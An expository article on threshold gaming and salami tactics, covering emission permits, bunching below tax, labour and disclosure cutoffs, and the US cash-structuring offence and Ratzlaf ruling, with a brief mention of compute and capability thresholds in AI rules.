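# Threshold gaming and salami tactics: keeping harm just below the point that triggers a response

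## Triggers, thresholds and the ways of staying under them

Threshold gaming means keeping a measured quantity below the value that triggers a response, without a matching reduction in the harm the quantity is meant to represent. For example, a depositor may split a large sum of cash into small deposits so that the bank files no report. In salami tactics, one rival makes repeated small gains at another's expense, each too small to provoke the response that the total would provoke. People have found ways to stay under fixed thresholds in taxation, banking, competition law and territorial disputes. Newer rules on artificial intelligence have the same problem, as many of them start to apply at a particular number.

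### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has four parts: a harm that somebody wants to limit, a measure that stands for the harm, a threshold at which the rule begins to apply, and a response once the measure reaches the threshold. For example, a hypothetical law might require a costly permit for any plant that emits 100 tonnes or more of a certain pollutant in a year. The harm is damage to the lungs of people downwind. The measure is tonnes emitted per year, which an inspector can read off a meter in the chimney. The threshold is 100 tonnes, and the response is the permit, along with the filters and inspections it requires. The owner of one plant wants to emit 130 tonnes a year.

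According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Who Has to Obtain a Title V Permit?*, a plant needs an operating permit if its actual or potential emissions of any air pollutant reach 100 tons a year, with lower thresholds in some areas.

A threshold is never set on the harm itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, points out that a threshold has to rest on what people can measure, and that it draws a discrete boundary while most risks vary continuously. With a threshold of 100 tonnes of pollution, for example, the hundredth tonne does the neighbours no more damage than the ninety-ninth, and 99 tonnes from a plant beside a school matter more than 99 tonnes from one in a desert.

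A trigger can be weak because the response it commits an agency to is weak. In *Decision Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, Nie and Schultz (2011) studied how US agencies manage public land and wildlife, and defined a trigger as a commitment, negotiated in advance, about what the agency will do if monitoring shows x or y. In some of their eight cases the promised action was detailed and legally binding, while in others crossing the line only gave the agency a list of measures it might take. The journal version, *Decision making triggers in adaptive management*, looked at three plans, for Columbia River salmon, for oil and gas drilling and for a protected habitat. It found limited enforceability and disputes over who designed, ran, interpreted and paid for the monitoring. There is little reason to game a trigger like that, because crossing it has few consequences.

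AI triggers have the same four parts. Export controls set limits on chip performance. Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers' own safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will act. One reason, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. Incident triggers require a report or a response after an event of a defined kind or severity.

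### Why rule-makers like fixed lines

Lawyers call a fixed line a rule and contrast it with a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which states an aim and leaves its application for later. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes a rule as attaching a determinate legal result to one or more triggering facts, such as driving over a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A court applying that limit has to settle only whether the driver exceeded it.

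The usual economic account comes from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules tend to take more work to write than standards, but less to interpret and apply. Someone has to study the pollutant once to arrive at a threshold of 100 tonnes, and after that an inspector only has to read a number. Under a ban on "unreasonable emissions", every owner would have to guess what the phrase means, and every court would have to work it out after the fact. Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out how a rule applies to their plans are more likely to comply with it.

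Fixed thresholds can also spare small operators. Bommasani and colleagues mention that US businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue can be exempt from record-keeping duties under federal labour law. Thresholds can constrain officials too. Nie and Schultz describe land agencies that had embraced flexible management partly because it left them more discretion, and they present triggers as a way of holding such agencies to their promises.

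The 100-tonne threshold can cover a harmless plant at 105 tonnes and miss one at 95 that does real damage. More importantly here, a clear threshold lets an honest owner plan ahead, but it also lets a less honest one work out exactly where to stop.

### The owner's options

The owner who wants to emit 130 tonnes without buying the permit has several options. One works only if the law is triggered by a yearly rise of more than 10 tonnes instead of a total of 100. For that case, suppose the plant emits 85 tonnes today.

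| What the owner does | What the regulator counts | What the plant releases | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds production back | 99 tonnes | 99 tonnes | Compliance |
| Shifts 31 tonnes to a pollutant outside the rule | 99 tonnes | 130 tonnes | Gaming, by relabelling |
| Divides the plant between two firms | 65 tonnes each | 130 tonnes | Gaming, by splitting |
| Falsifies the meter | 99 tonnes, falsely | 130 tonnes | Fraud |
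| Adds 9 tonnes a year (yearly-rise trigger) | A rise of 9 tonnes, five times | 130 tonnes after five years | Gaming, by splitting over time |

An owner who holds emissions to 99 tonnes, one tonne below the threshold, is doing what the law intended, even if grudgingly. A cluster of plants at 99 tonnes is therefore not in itself proof of gaming. US practice adds a safeguard by counting what a plant could emit as well as what it does emit. EPA's *True Minor Source and Synthetic Minor Source Permits* applies the label "true minor source" only to plants that fall below the major-source thresholds without any enforceable restriction on their potential emissions. To count as minor, a plant whose equipment could emit 130 tonnes needs such a restriction, not just the owner's promise to run it below capacity.

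Relabelling, which means moving activity into a category that the measure does not count, is harder to judge. If the substitute pollutant is harmless, the owner has solved the problem and deserves no blame. If it is just as bad for the neighbours, 31 tonnes of harmful emissions go uncounted. Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, used the US inventory of toxic releases to follow plants in counties where the Clean Air Act restricted air emissions, and estimated that regulated plants raised their water emissions by 105 percent. In the working-paper version, Gibson (2016) also estimated that regulating an average plant raised air emissions at the same firm's unregulated plants by 13 percent, and that this leakage offset 57 percent of the reductions by regulated firms. Because these rules varied by county, the study measures substitution in general rather than avoidance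 of a particular tonnage threshold, but it shows that a fall in the counted pollutant can badly overstate the fall in pollution.

Splitting leaves the air as it would have been at 130 tonnes, whether the two firms are independent or exist only on paper, but the law treats these cases differently. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited activities and circumvention* section, dividing ownership of an operation within one facility, with no real change in control, does not alter which US air standards apply to it. The same section bars owners from intentionally dividing a reconstruction into phases to avoid the requirements for new sources, and the Code's *Circumvention* section bars them from carrying out an operation piecemeal to escape a standard that covers only operations above a certain size. Such rules would be unnecessary if nobody had expected owners to try these tactics.

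Real regulations also include a trigger similar to the yearly-rise one. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) contains a level of 100 tons a year, at which certain kinds of plant become major sources, and a test for a "significant emissions increase", which adds up the increases across all the units involved. An owner who faced only the yearly test could eventually reach any total by keeping each year's increase small enough. The classic form of salami tactics is the same move made by one state against another.

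Falsifying the meter differs from all of these because the owner's report is untrue. In relabelling and splitting, every figure the owner reports can be correct. Some cases fall between the two, such as dilution. Where a standard limits the concentration of a pollutant, an owner can blow clean air into the chimney, which lowers the concentration and gives an accurate reading while the same quantity of pollutant leaves the plant. US regulations treat this as a form of concealment, but without that provision it would be gaming. When a legislature closes a gap, it turns some gaming into lawbreaking without changing the distinction between gaming and compliance, which depends on what happens to the harm.

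### When staying under a line is a success

Staying below a threshold is gaming if the measured quantity falls but the harm does not. It is a success if the harm falls too. Both are compared with what the owner would have done without the rule, so an owner who would have emitted 130 tonnes but emits 99 has cut the harm, even though 99 tonnes still do some damage.

Computer scientists have formalized this for automated decisions about people. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants learn of this and contribute more. If contributing makes them better engineers, the scoring has improved them. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores but not their skill. Gaming changes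 only the verdict, Ŷ, while improvement also changes the true quality, Y. Miller and colleagues say that a rule incentivizes improvement if the average of Y is higher after people have responded to the rule than before, and gaming otherwise.

Because that figure is an average, a permit law could cut total pollution, and so pass the test, while a minority of owners shift all of theirs into the river. Calculating the figure also requires knowing what causes what, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably induces improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the measure. A regulator who has never asked where the missing 31 tonnes might go cannot tell from the chimney readings whether the law is working.

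### What makes gaming pay

Threshold gaming is worthwhile when people know where the threshold is, the consequences increase sharply once it is crossed, and the measured quantity is easier to change than the harm itself.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the plant's owner earns $20,000 a year from each tonne's worth of production and that the permit costs $1 million a year. Running at 130 tonnes with a permit earns $1.6 million, while holding back to 99 tonnes without one earns $1.98 million, so the owner would rather cut production than buy the permit. But if shifting a tonne to the uncounted pollutant costs $5,000, the owner can shift 31 tonnes for $155,000 and keep about $2.45 million. If shifting costs $25,000 a tonne, the owner keeps only about $1.83 million, less than by cutting production. Gaming is therefore more profitable than cutting production only when shifting a tonne costs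 less than $20,000, the income lost by not producing that tonne's worth.

The jump makes a tiny adjustment very valuable. An owner heading for 101 tonnes saves $1 million by shifting two of them. Economists call a threshold like this, where total cost jumps, a notch. If the law instead charged $10,000 for each tonne above 100, the threshold would be a kink, where the cost of further tonnes rises but the total does not jump. The owner at 101 tonnes would then save $10,000 by shifting one. Owners can therefore gain from gaming a threshold without a jump, but the jump accounts for most of the possible saving near the threshold.

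The most direct recent test of how knowing the line affects behaviour is a simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026). Eighty simulated firms in each market learned by trial and error which of seven strategies, from generous over-compliance to open violation, paid best under either a vague rule or a precise, machine-readable one. With the precise rule, the share of firms just inside the line rose from 0.367 to 0.411, and an index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. Outright violations also rose. In the model, precise rules also let firms adjust faster and copy profitable rivals more readily, so the result partly follows from the model's assumptions. The simulation shows that clearer rules can raise harm, but not how often they do.

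Whether people game a threshold or improve depends on the relative effort or expense of each. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who face a pass mark and cannot be sure that either course will get them over it. They choose real improvement when its extra chance of passing is worth more than the extra effort or expense. Miller and colleagues give a small example in which a rule based only on a symptom of quality can still lead to real improvement. Let X be a cause of true quality, Y that quality, and Z a symptom of it, and let the rule depend only on Z. Changing X and Z takes effort, given by a table C whose entry C₁₂ is negative when changing the two together takes less effort than changing them separately. The resulting improvement in Y is exactly −C₁₂, so people improve when C₁₂ is negative, but when it is zero they raise Z without changing Y.

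In the plant's case, a crude measure can therefore be good enough if burning cleaner fuel is the cheapest way to lower the reading. A threshold that works today can also stop working once somebody invents a cheaper way to lower it, even though the law and the harm have not changed.

### Slow harm that nobody steers

Suppose the plant's emissions start at 85 tonnes and rise by 9 tonnes a year because its seals are wearing out and leaking. After five years it emits 130 tonnes, and the yearly-rise trigger has never applied. The readings are the same as when the owner expanded in careful steps, but this is unsteered drift, and nobody has gamed anything.

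The two cases differ in what would happen without the trigger. The expanding owner would build everything at once, while the seals would leak on the same schedule. A regulator cannot see this difference from the yearly readings alone and needs other evidence, such as construction plans or letters to investors. The distinction also affects the remedy. The US ban on phasing depends on intent, so it covers the owner with a plan but not the worn seals. A rule that added the five years together would cover both.

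Drift can also turn into gaming, as when an owner discovers the leak, works out that it will stay under 10 tonnes a year, and puts off the repair for that reason.

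## Bunching just below a cutoff

One plant's yearly readings can't show whether its owner deliberately kept them below the threshold, but readings from several thousand plants can help show whether owners do this. Leaking seals push plants past 100 tonnes about as quickly as past 90, so accidental increases don't create a cluster just below the threshold. Owners who control their readings stop at 99, which leaves more plants there than expected and fewer at 101 or 102. Economists call this excess just below a threshold bunching. They have looked for it in tax returns, company accounts and air-quality records, and at some thresholds they have found none.

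### Who stops at the line

Suppose every firm has an ideal size b, the size it would choose if no rule applied, and a firm of size x earns bx − x²/2. Earnings peak at x = b, where they equal b²/2. A firm d units away from its ideal size loses d²/2, so a small departure costs little. One unit costs 0.5 and ten units cost 50.

Now suppose a law charges a lump sum F = 50 to any firm larger than T = 100. The charge makes the threshold a notch. Firms with an ideal size of 100 or less can ignore it. A firm with a larger ideal size b can grow to b and pay, which earns b²/2 − 50, or stop at 100, which earns b²/2 − (b − 100)²/2. Stopping is better when (b − 100)²/2 is less than 50, so when b is below 110. For any threshold and charge, firms stop at T if their ideal size is between T and T + √(2F). A firm with an ideal size of 106 gives up 18 by stopping and saves 50. A firm with an ideal size of 115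 would give up 112.5, so it grows and pays.

Every firm with an ideal size between 100 and 110 therefore chooses exactly 100, which leaves a gap between 100 and 110. The range of firms that stop at 100 grows with the square root of the charge, so a charge four times as large only doubles it. A kink also makes firms bunch at the threshold, but it leaves no gap above it.

So far, every firm that reports 100 really is at 100. Now suppose firms can hide units from the count at a cost of 1 each. A firm with ideal size b earns b − x from its last unit when it runs at size x, so a unit is worth running and hiding only while b − x is more than 1. A firm that hides therefore runs at b − 1, reports 100 and earns (b − 1)²/2 + 100. It would earn b²/2 − 50 if it reported honestly and paid, so hiding is better as long as b is below 150.5. Firms with ideal sizes from 101 to 150.5 now all report 100 while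 operating at b − 1. For example, a firm with an ideal size of 130 runs at 129, hides 29 units and earns 8,420.5. It would earn 8,400 by paying and 8,000 by really stopping at 100. Firms with ideal sizes between 100 and 101 do stop at 100, because the extra fraction of a unit isn't worth hiding.

The table works this out for several hiding costs, on the assumption that there are ten firms for each unit of b.

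| Cost of hiding one unit | Firms reporting 100 that would otherwise be larger | Total cut in reported size | Total cut in actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more (nobody hides) | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 125 | 781 | 500 |
| 2 | 260 | 3,380 | 500 |
| 1 | 505 | 12,751 | 500 |

As hiding gets cheaper, more firms join the pile but each cuts its actual size by less. When firms are spread evenly, these two effects cancel, so the pile is five times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, but the total cut in actual size is the same. The trigger is also much less effective in the bottom row, because the 405 firms with ideal sizes from 110 to 150.5 pay nothing when they would otherwise have paid the charge. If the charge represents filters that a polluting plant must install, these firms never install them.

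Economists call a change in a firm's actual size a real response, and a change only in the size it declares a reporting response. Counting firms by their declared size does not show which response occurred.

### How economists estimate the pile

To measure bunching, an economist needs to know how many firms would have stood near the threshold if it did not exist. Nobody can observe that number, so it has to come from the shape of the rest of the distribution. DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025), in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, apply the usual method to US companies near a line of $10 million in assets:

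1. Sort the companies with assets of $7 million to $13 million into bins $50,000 wide, and count the companies in each bin.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a window around $10 million where companies may have moved.
3. Extend the curve across the window. Its height there is the expected number of companies.
4. Add up the differences between actual and expected counts just below the line (the excess) and just above it (the missing companies).

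The regression is cⱼ = β₀ + β₁zⱼ + β₂zⱼ² + … + βₚzⱼᵖ + Σₖ γₖ·1[zⱼ = k] + error, where cⱼ is the number of firms in bin j and zⱼ is the bin's midpoint. Each γₖ absorbs the deviation in one bin inside the window, so the expected count ĉⱼ comes from the β terms alone. The excess is the sum of cⱼ − ĉⱼ over the window's bins below the cutoff. DeBacker and colleagues find the top of the window by raising it until the number of firms missing above the cutoff equals the excess below it. This assumes that no firm closed or split into smaller firms to avoid the cutoff.

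Bunching estimates assume that the distribution would have been smooth without the cutoff. Researchers can check this by looking for a pile at the same value in years when the rule did not exist, or at values where no rule applies. In *The Costs of Firm Growth*, Miglino and Roma did the second for all active Italian firms in 2022, about 4.55 million, estimating bunching at every multiple of €5,000 in revenue from €10,000 to €9 million. At €65,000, where sole proprietors lost a flat-tax regime, the number of firms just below the line was 29 percent higher than expected, a larger excess than at 99.9 percent of the other values. At €4 million, above which certain companies must appoint a board of auditors, the excess was only 1.3 percent. About 30 percent of the other values had an excess at least as large, so the revenue data alone are weak evidence that firms were staying below that line because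 of the rule.

Noise can also hide real bunching. Firms rarely hit a target size exactly, and databases often measure size slightly differently from the law. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, simulated firms around a 50-employee line with different amounts of measurement error. Under the same simulated law, the bunching was visible as a bulge with an error parameter of 0.15 but almost impossible to see at 0.5.

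### Real and reported responses

The French labour code has long been the standard example of a notch. At 50 employees a firm had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. Garicano and colleagues used tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, mainly about 200,000 manufacturers, and found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a sharp fall at 50. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, which forms a straight line when size and frequency are both plotted on logarithmic scales. In France the line broke at 50 and continued at a lower level. From this they estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. With French wages only partly able to adjust, they put the loss at 3.4 percent of GDP.

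The tax records contain the number of employees that each employer declared. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated that number from payroll records, which list every employee's start date, end date and hours, and for which errors bring heavy fines. When they used the tax form's exact definition, a headcount averaged over the ends of four quarters, the spike at 49 disappeared.

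They then compared the two figures firm by firm. Only 10 to 20 percent of firms declared the right number, so sloppiness was common at every size. But the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. Carelessness doesn't easily explain the pattern above it, where firms with 50 employees were suddenly more likely to leave out one person, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought the declared total to 49.

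In law, the declared figure shouldn't have mattered, because the labour code uses a full-time-equivalent workforce that employers had to calculate month by month. That number is hard to work out and isn't public, so the declared figure is often the only one a trade union or an employee can look up. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with an active works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared size passed 49. In practice, the trigger had come to depend on a number that employers reported themselves and no official checked, so understating it was closer to falsifying a measurement than to relabelling.

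The two studies are partly compatible. Garicano and colleagues also looked at payroll data and saw a weaker jump there, but they reported a similar cost because their estimate relies mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50 and much less on the spike. Askenazy and colleagues reply that such estimates assume firms above the line obey the law, and many evidently don't. The payroll data are strong evidence that the spike itself is mostly misreporting, but how much the duties held back the real growth of French firms remains unsettled.

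Several US disclosure rules depend on a firm's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, which firms can change without misreporting it. Firms below $25 million have had lighter disclosure duties since 1992 (a threshold later raised to $75 million), firms below $75 million have been exempt from an outside audit of their internal controls since the early 2000s, and newly listed firms below $700 million have had several exemptions since 2012. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, collected the float that listed firms declared in their annual reports from 1994 to 2018. They found significant bunching below all three thresholds in the years the rules applied, and none before a threshold existed or after it was abolished.

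Firms near the cutoffs mostly got under them by replacing equity with debt. Ewens and colleagues found no change in the firms' operations or in the share of stock that insiders held. The public still owns a business of the same size with the same managers, but has somewhat less money in the shares. If the audit is meant to protect that money, the swap slightly reduces the amount at risk without improving the accounts.

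Swapping debt for equity moves a firm away from its preferred mix of financing, and Ewens and colleagues used the cost of doing so to estimate the cost of the rules. Firms just above a cutoff need only a small swap to avoid a rule, while firms far above it would need a far more expensive one. Between them is a marginal firm for which the swap costs exactly as much as the rule, which in the model above is the firm with an ideal size of 110. An earlier version of the study, summarised by the researchers in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the marginal firm's yearly cost at $26,000 at the lowest cutoff, $122,000 at the middle one and $743,000 at the highest. The 2022 version estimates the lasting cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of the median firm's market value. These figures depend on an outside estimate of what the wrong amount of debt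 costs a firm, though the researchers report similar results with an alternative estimate.

Two studies from China found evidence of altered reporting where the government rewarded reaching a target number. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined a tax cut for firms whose research spending reached a set share of sales. Firms bunched just above the cutoff because they had to reach it to qualify. Part of the extra research was real, and part was administrative spending relabelled as research. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, studied the daily air-pollution readings that Chinese cities reported to the central government, which counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if the index was 100 or lower. Many cities' readings showed a suspicious break at 100, and the anomalies were more likely on days when they would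 be hard to detect. A city cannot easily lower its pollution by a few points on a given day, so such a sharp break suggests that cities altered the readings they reported.

Among these cases, the firms and cities that adjusted their reported numbers the most were those that supplied the numbers themselves and faced little checking. A firm that really stays at 49 people to avoid the works council requirement is complying, like the plant owner who holds back to 99 tonnes.

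### Shortfalls far above the line

Bunching estimates cover only a narrow range of firm sizes around the threshold. In the simple model that is enough, because a firm with an ideal size of 200 pays its 50 and stays at 200. Real firms grow in steps, however, and a firm that puts off crossing the threshold this year starts next year smaller than it would have been.

Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, explain the mechanism with two firm sizes, small and large. Each year a small firm becomes large with probability q, and a large one becomes small with probability h, so the long-run share of large firms is q/(q + h). If a threshold deters a fraction p of the firms that would have grown, the share falls to (1 − p)q/((1 − p)q + h). With invented values of q = h = 0.1, half of all firms are large without the threshold, and about 44 percent are large if p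 is 0.2. The loss is spread across the whole range of large sizes, because firms that never crossed the threshold would have kept growing to different sizes.

They tested this on a Finnish payroll tax. From 1973 to 2009, firms whose yearly capital depreciation exceeded €50,500 paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms just below that threshold. Firms whose depreciation was small compared with their wage bill were exempt from the higher rate. While the threshold was in force, about 18 percent fewer firms were above it than would have been otherwise, and the shortage extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. Their prediction of how firms would be distributed without the threshold used only data from before the tax was abolished, and it closely matched the actual distribution afterward.

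The abolition also let researchers estimate how the tax had affected firms. The standard method, which compares firms above and below the line before and after the change, showed almost no effect. But some firms were below the line because of the tax, so the tax had affected the comparison group too. After correcting for this, Jysmä and colleagues estimate that the tax had lowered employment, capital and value added at the affected firms by about 10 percent. The correction assumes that the firms the tax held back resembled other small firms, which nobody can test directly.

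This is also a problem for the usual way of estimating bunching, because the smooth curve in step 2 assumes that the threshold doesn't affect firms outside the window. If the threshold has reduced the number of firms many times its size, the curve is fitted to counts that are already too low, and the loss of firms can be large even when the bunching is modest. Finland had some bunching, but it was small compared with the shortage of larger firms.

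The Finnish firms actually ended up smaller, so the shortfall is a harm caused by having a threshold at all, not evidence of gaming. This matters because a regulator who finds no bunching below the threshold may conclude that it does no damage.

### Thresholds with little or no bunching

A second study of the $75 million float line, Dharmapala's *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (2023), found a less dramatic result. It sorted firms' floats from 1993 to 2015 into $1 million bins. From 2003, when the audit duty began to depend on the line, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13 percent. Almost all of the excess came from 2003 to 2009, with very little from 2010 to 2015.

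Dharmapala thinks this casts doubt on claims that the rules are a heavy burden, but he notes that few firms may bunch either because the rule costs them little or because moving the float is expensive. The size of the pile is consistent with either explanation. He leans towards the first because earlier accounting studies found firms managing their float in many ways, such as buying back shares, paying out more to shareholders, or announcing bad news in the quarter used to measure the float. Firms that expected high audit costs also tended to count more of their shareholders as insiders, which removes those holders' shares from the float. Ewens and colleagues arrive at a larger burden from the same kind of data because they put a figure on the cost of moving the float, which Dharmapala says researchers cannot readily observe. They also estimate that the total cost of the rules fell after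 the first few years, which fits the disappearance of the pile.

Klimsa and Ullmann (2022), in *Threshold-dependent tax enforcement and the size distribution of firms*, found no sign that German firms kept themselves below the size cutoffs at which audit risk rises. They studied tax returns from about 2.7 million firms, which the tax authorities sort into four size classes. In 2010 the authorities audited 21.1 percent of firms in the top class, 6.9 percent in the next, 3.5 percent in the one below and 1 percent of the smallest. A firm just over the top cutoff faced three times the audit risk of a firm just under it, and the finance ministry published the cutoffs and audit rates on its website. Because they had official data on so many firms, the researchers consider it unlikely that they missed an effect.

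They explain the result by two difficulties firms faced. The first was adjusting their figures. A German firm moved up a class if either its profit or its revenue passed the line, so it had to control both to stay below. A firm can trim its profit in December by bringing forward some spending, but revenue is much harder to change at the last minute. The second was knowing where the line was, because the lines differed by industry and rose over time, and the authorities assigned firms to classes only once every three years. Spain had a single revenue line for its large-taxpayer unit, and earlier research found firms bunching below it, mostly by under-reporting revenue. In Jamaica, where the rule combined revenue with taxes paid, another study found no bunching.

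This account is plausible, but it rests on comparing a few countries that also differ in other ways. Nobody has tested whether German firms would start to bunch if the authorities switched to a single, permanent revenue cutoff.

US tax audits provide better evidence of how the stakes affect bunching, because the cutoff stayed the same while the consequence of crossing it changed. From 2002, companies with at least $10 million in assets came under the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) division for large businesses. DeBacker and colleagues found no bunching in 2002 and 2003, when companies just above the cutoff faced an audit rate 7.5 percentage points higher than those just below. In 2004 and 2005 the gap widened to 13.7 points, and companies near the cutoff reduced their reported assets by about $0.5 million, or 5 percent. The gap stayed wide until 2008. When it shrank to about 4 points in 2009,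 the bunching disappeared.

From 2004, companies above the line also had to file a new and more detailed tax form, which could have caused the bunching on its own. But the form was still compulsory in 2009 and 2010, when the bunching was gone. S corporations, whose profits are taxed in their owners' hands and which the IRS seldom audits, had to file the form from 2006 but did not bunch that year or the next. They did bunch in 2008 and 2009, which audits don't explain very well because the audit gap for S corporations was only 1.4 points in those years. Still, most of the evidence suggests that audits caused the bunching.

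It is unclear whether the US companies were really smaller or only looked smaller on paper. DeBacker and colleagues found no difference in the mix of assets reported by companies bunched below the cutoff, and no sign that those companies used the lower scrutiny to pay less tax. They estimate that a typical audit cost a company about $6,700 in time and $50,000 in extra tax, so avoiding an added 10 percent chance of an audit saved roughly $5,670 a year on average, a small amount for a company with $10 million in assets.

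### Frictions and when to expect gaming

Both of the German explanations fit into the simple model. First, suppose steering its size costs a firm a fixed amount K, which covers forecasts, an accountant's time and awkward conversations with staff. A firm with an ideal size b between 100 and 110 gains 50 − (b − 100)²/2 by stopping at the line, so it stops only if that gain exceeds K. With K = 32, only firms with ideal sizes up to 106 stop. With K at 50 or more, no firm stops, although the charge is as large as before. Second, suppose only a third of firms know where the line is. The pile is then a third of its full size, and the firms missing from it end up in the range above the line that would otherwise be empty.

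In real data, firms just above a notch, where no fully informed and flexible firm would choose to be, are a sign of friction or data errors. They also indicate that the bunching below the notch understates how many firms would prefer to be there.

In the Italian results, the amount of bunching varied with the measure used. A board of auditors becomes compulsory when a company exceeds any one of three thresholds for two years running: €4 million in revenue, €4 million in assets or 20 employees. Miglino and Roma found an excess of 1.3 percent at the revenue threshold, 8.6 percent at the asset threshold and 13 percent at the employee threshold, although all three trigger the same obligation. They warn against comparing the raw figures because each measure responds differently, so they estimate how easily firms adjust each one before estimating what the rules cost. They found no bunching at several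 thresholds where only the accounting format changes, and they estimate that those rules cost close to nothing. But those thresholds also use a two-out-of-three test, so firms may not have bunched there partly because the test is hard to avoid, and not only because the rules cost little to meet.

Gaming is most likely when the cutoff is permanent and the person who gains from a low number also supplies it. Even at a well-known cutoff with a sharp jump, gaming is less likely when the number comes from someone else's records, or when several measures count at once and some are hard to change late in the year. The French payroll and tax data describe the same firms, but only the figure that employers could write down themselves has a spike.

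Bunching can also appear later at a cutoff that shows none now. American companies ignored the $10 million asset cutoff for two years, then started to bunch below it when the IRS began auditing much more heavily above it, though the cutoff had not changed. A regulator who strengthens the response to a trigger should therefore expect more bunching below it and check the distribution again afterwards.

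## Splitting one large act into small ones

A French firm that wanted to be counted as having 49 employees had to turn workers away or misreport how many it had. Cash is much easier to keep under a threshold, because two deposits of $9,000 put the same money in the bank as one of $18,000. US lawmakers set a threshold for reporting cash transactions, customers split their transactions to stay under it, and lawmakers then made the splitting a crime. Judges and auditors have argued ever since about whom that crime should cover.

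### How splitting cash became a crime

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks. Under the Treasury's rules, a bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. The U.S. Supreme Court notes in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) that the Treasury could have put the same duty on customers but left it with the banks. According to the transcript of the 1993 hearing in that case, a government lawyer explained that the Treasury had not wanted to annoy bank customers with forms.

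A customer who split a large sum therefore broke no duty of his own. The defendant in a 1983 federal appeals case, Tobon-Builes, had turned about $185,200 in cash into roughly 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and some under false names. Prosecutors charged him with concealing facts from the government, and the court agreed that this was a crime. Other appeals courts refused to punish splitting because no law prohibited it.

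Congress settled the disagreement in October 1986 by creating the offence of structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". A Senate committee explained that someone who buys two $9,000 cashier's checks at two banks so that neither bank files a report is liable, but someone who buys them for any other reason is not. Splitting $2,000 into four payments of $500 is not an offence either, because the full $2,000 would not have required a report.

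### Waldemar Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

On October 20, 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check of any size without a report. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cashier's checks for $9,500, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two checks but cancelled when staff said this would mean a report. He paid off $76,000 that way, and over the following weeks he sent other people to buy more checks.

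Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid the reports, but said in his defence that he hadn't known splitting was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that this didn't matter, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four in January 1994.

The case depended on the meaning of "willfully". The structuring offence had no penalty of its own, so prosecutors relied on a general section that punished anyone "willfully violating" the Act. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that the offence already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" must also require knowledge that structuring was illegal. Courts had already read the word that way in other parts of the Act.

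Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the word "willfully" still served a purpose in sections that did not describe a state of mind. He thought the earlier cases were a poor guide because a bank that knows it must report a transaction necessarily knows that failing to report it is unlawful. Customers have no duty to report, so they can know about the bank's duty without knowing that evading it is a crime. In his view, the usual rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse applied, particularly to someone who already knew that the government regulated large cash payments.

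The justices also disagreed about whether structuring is wrong in itself. Ginsburg described a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week instead of making one larger deposit, because the tax authorities can see the reports and she wants to lower her chance of an audit. Other people might split deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. At the hearing one justice found this hard to believe, since the bank fills out the form and the customer pays nothing, and said that avoiding such a "nonburden" suggested wrongdoing. The government's lawyer said Congress had drawn a line and also told people that "you can't go near it". He conceded that a small-business owner who switched from one weekly deposit to two, just to avoid the reports, would be committing a crime, though he hoped nobody would prosecute it.

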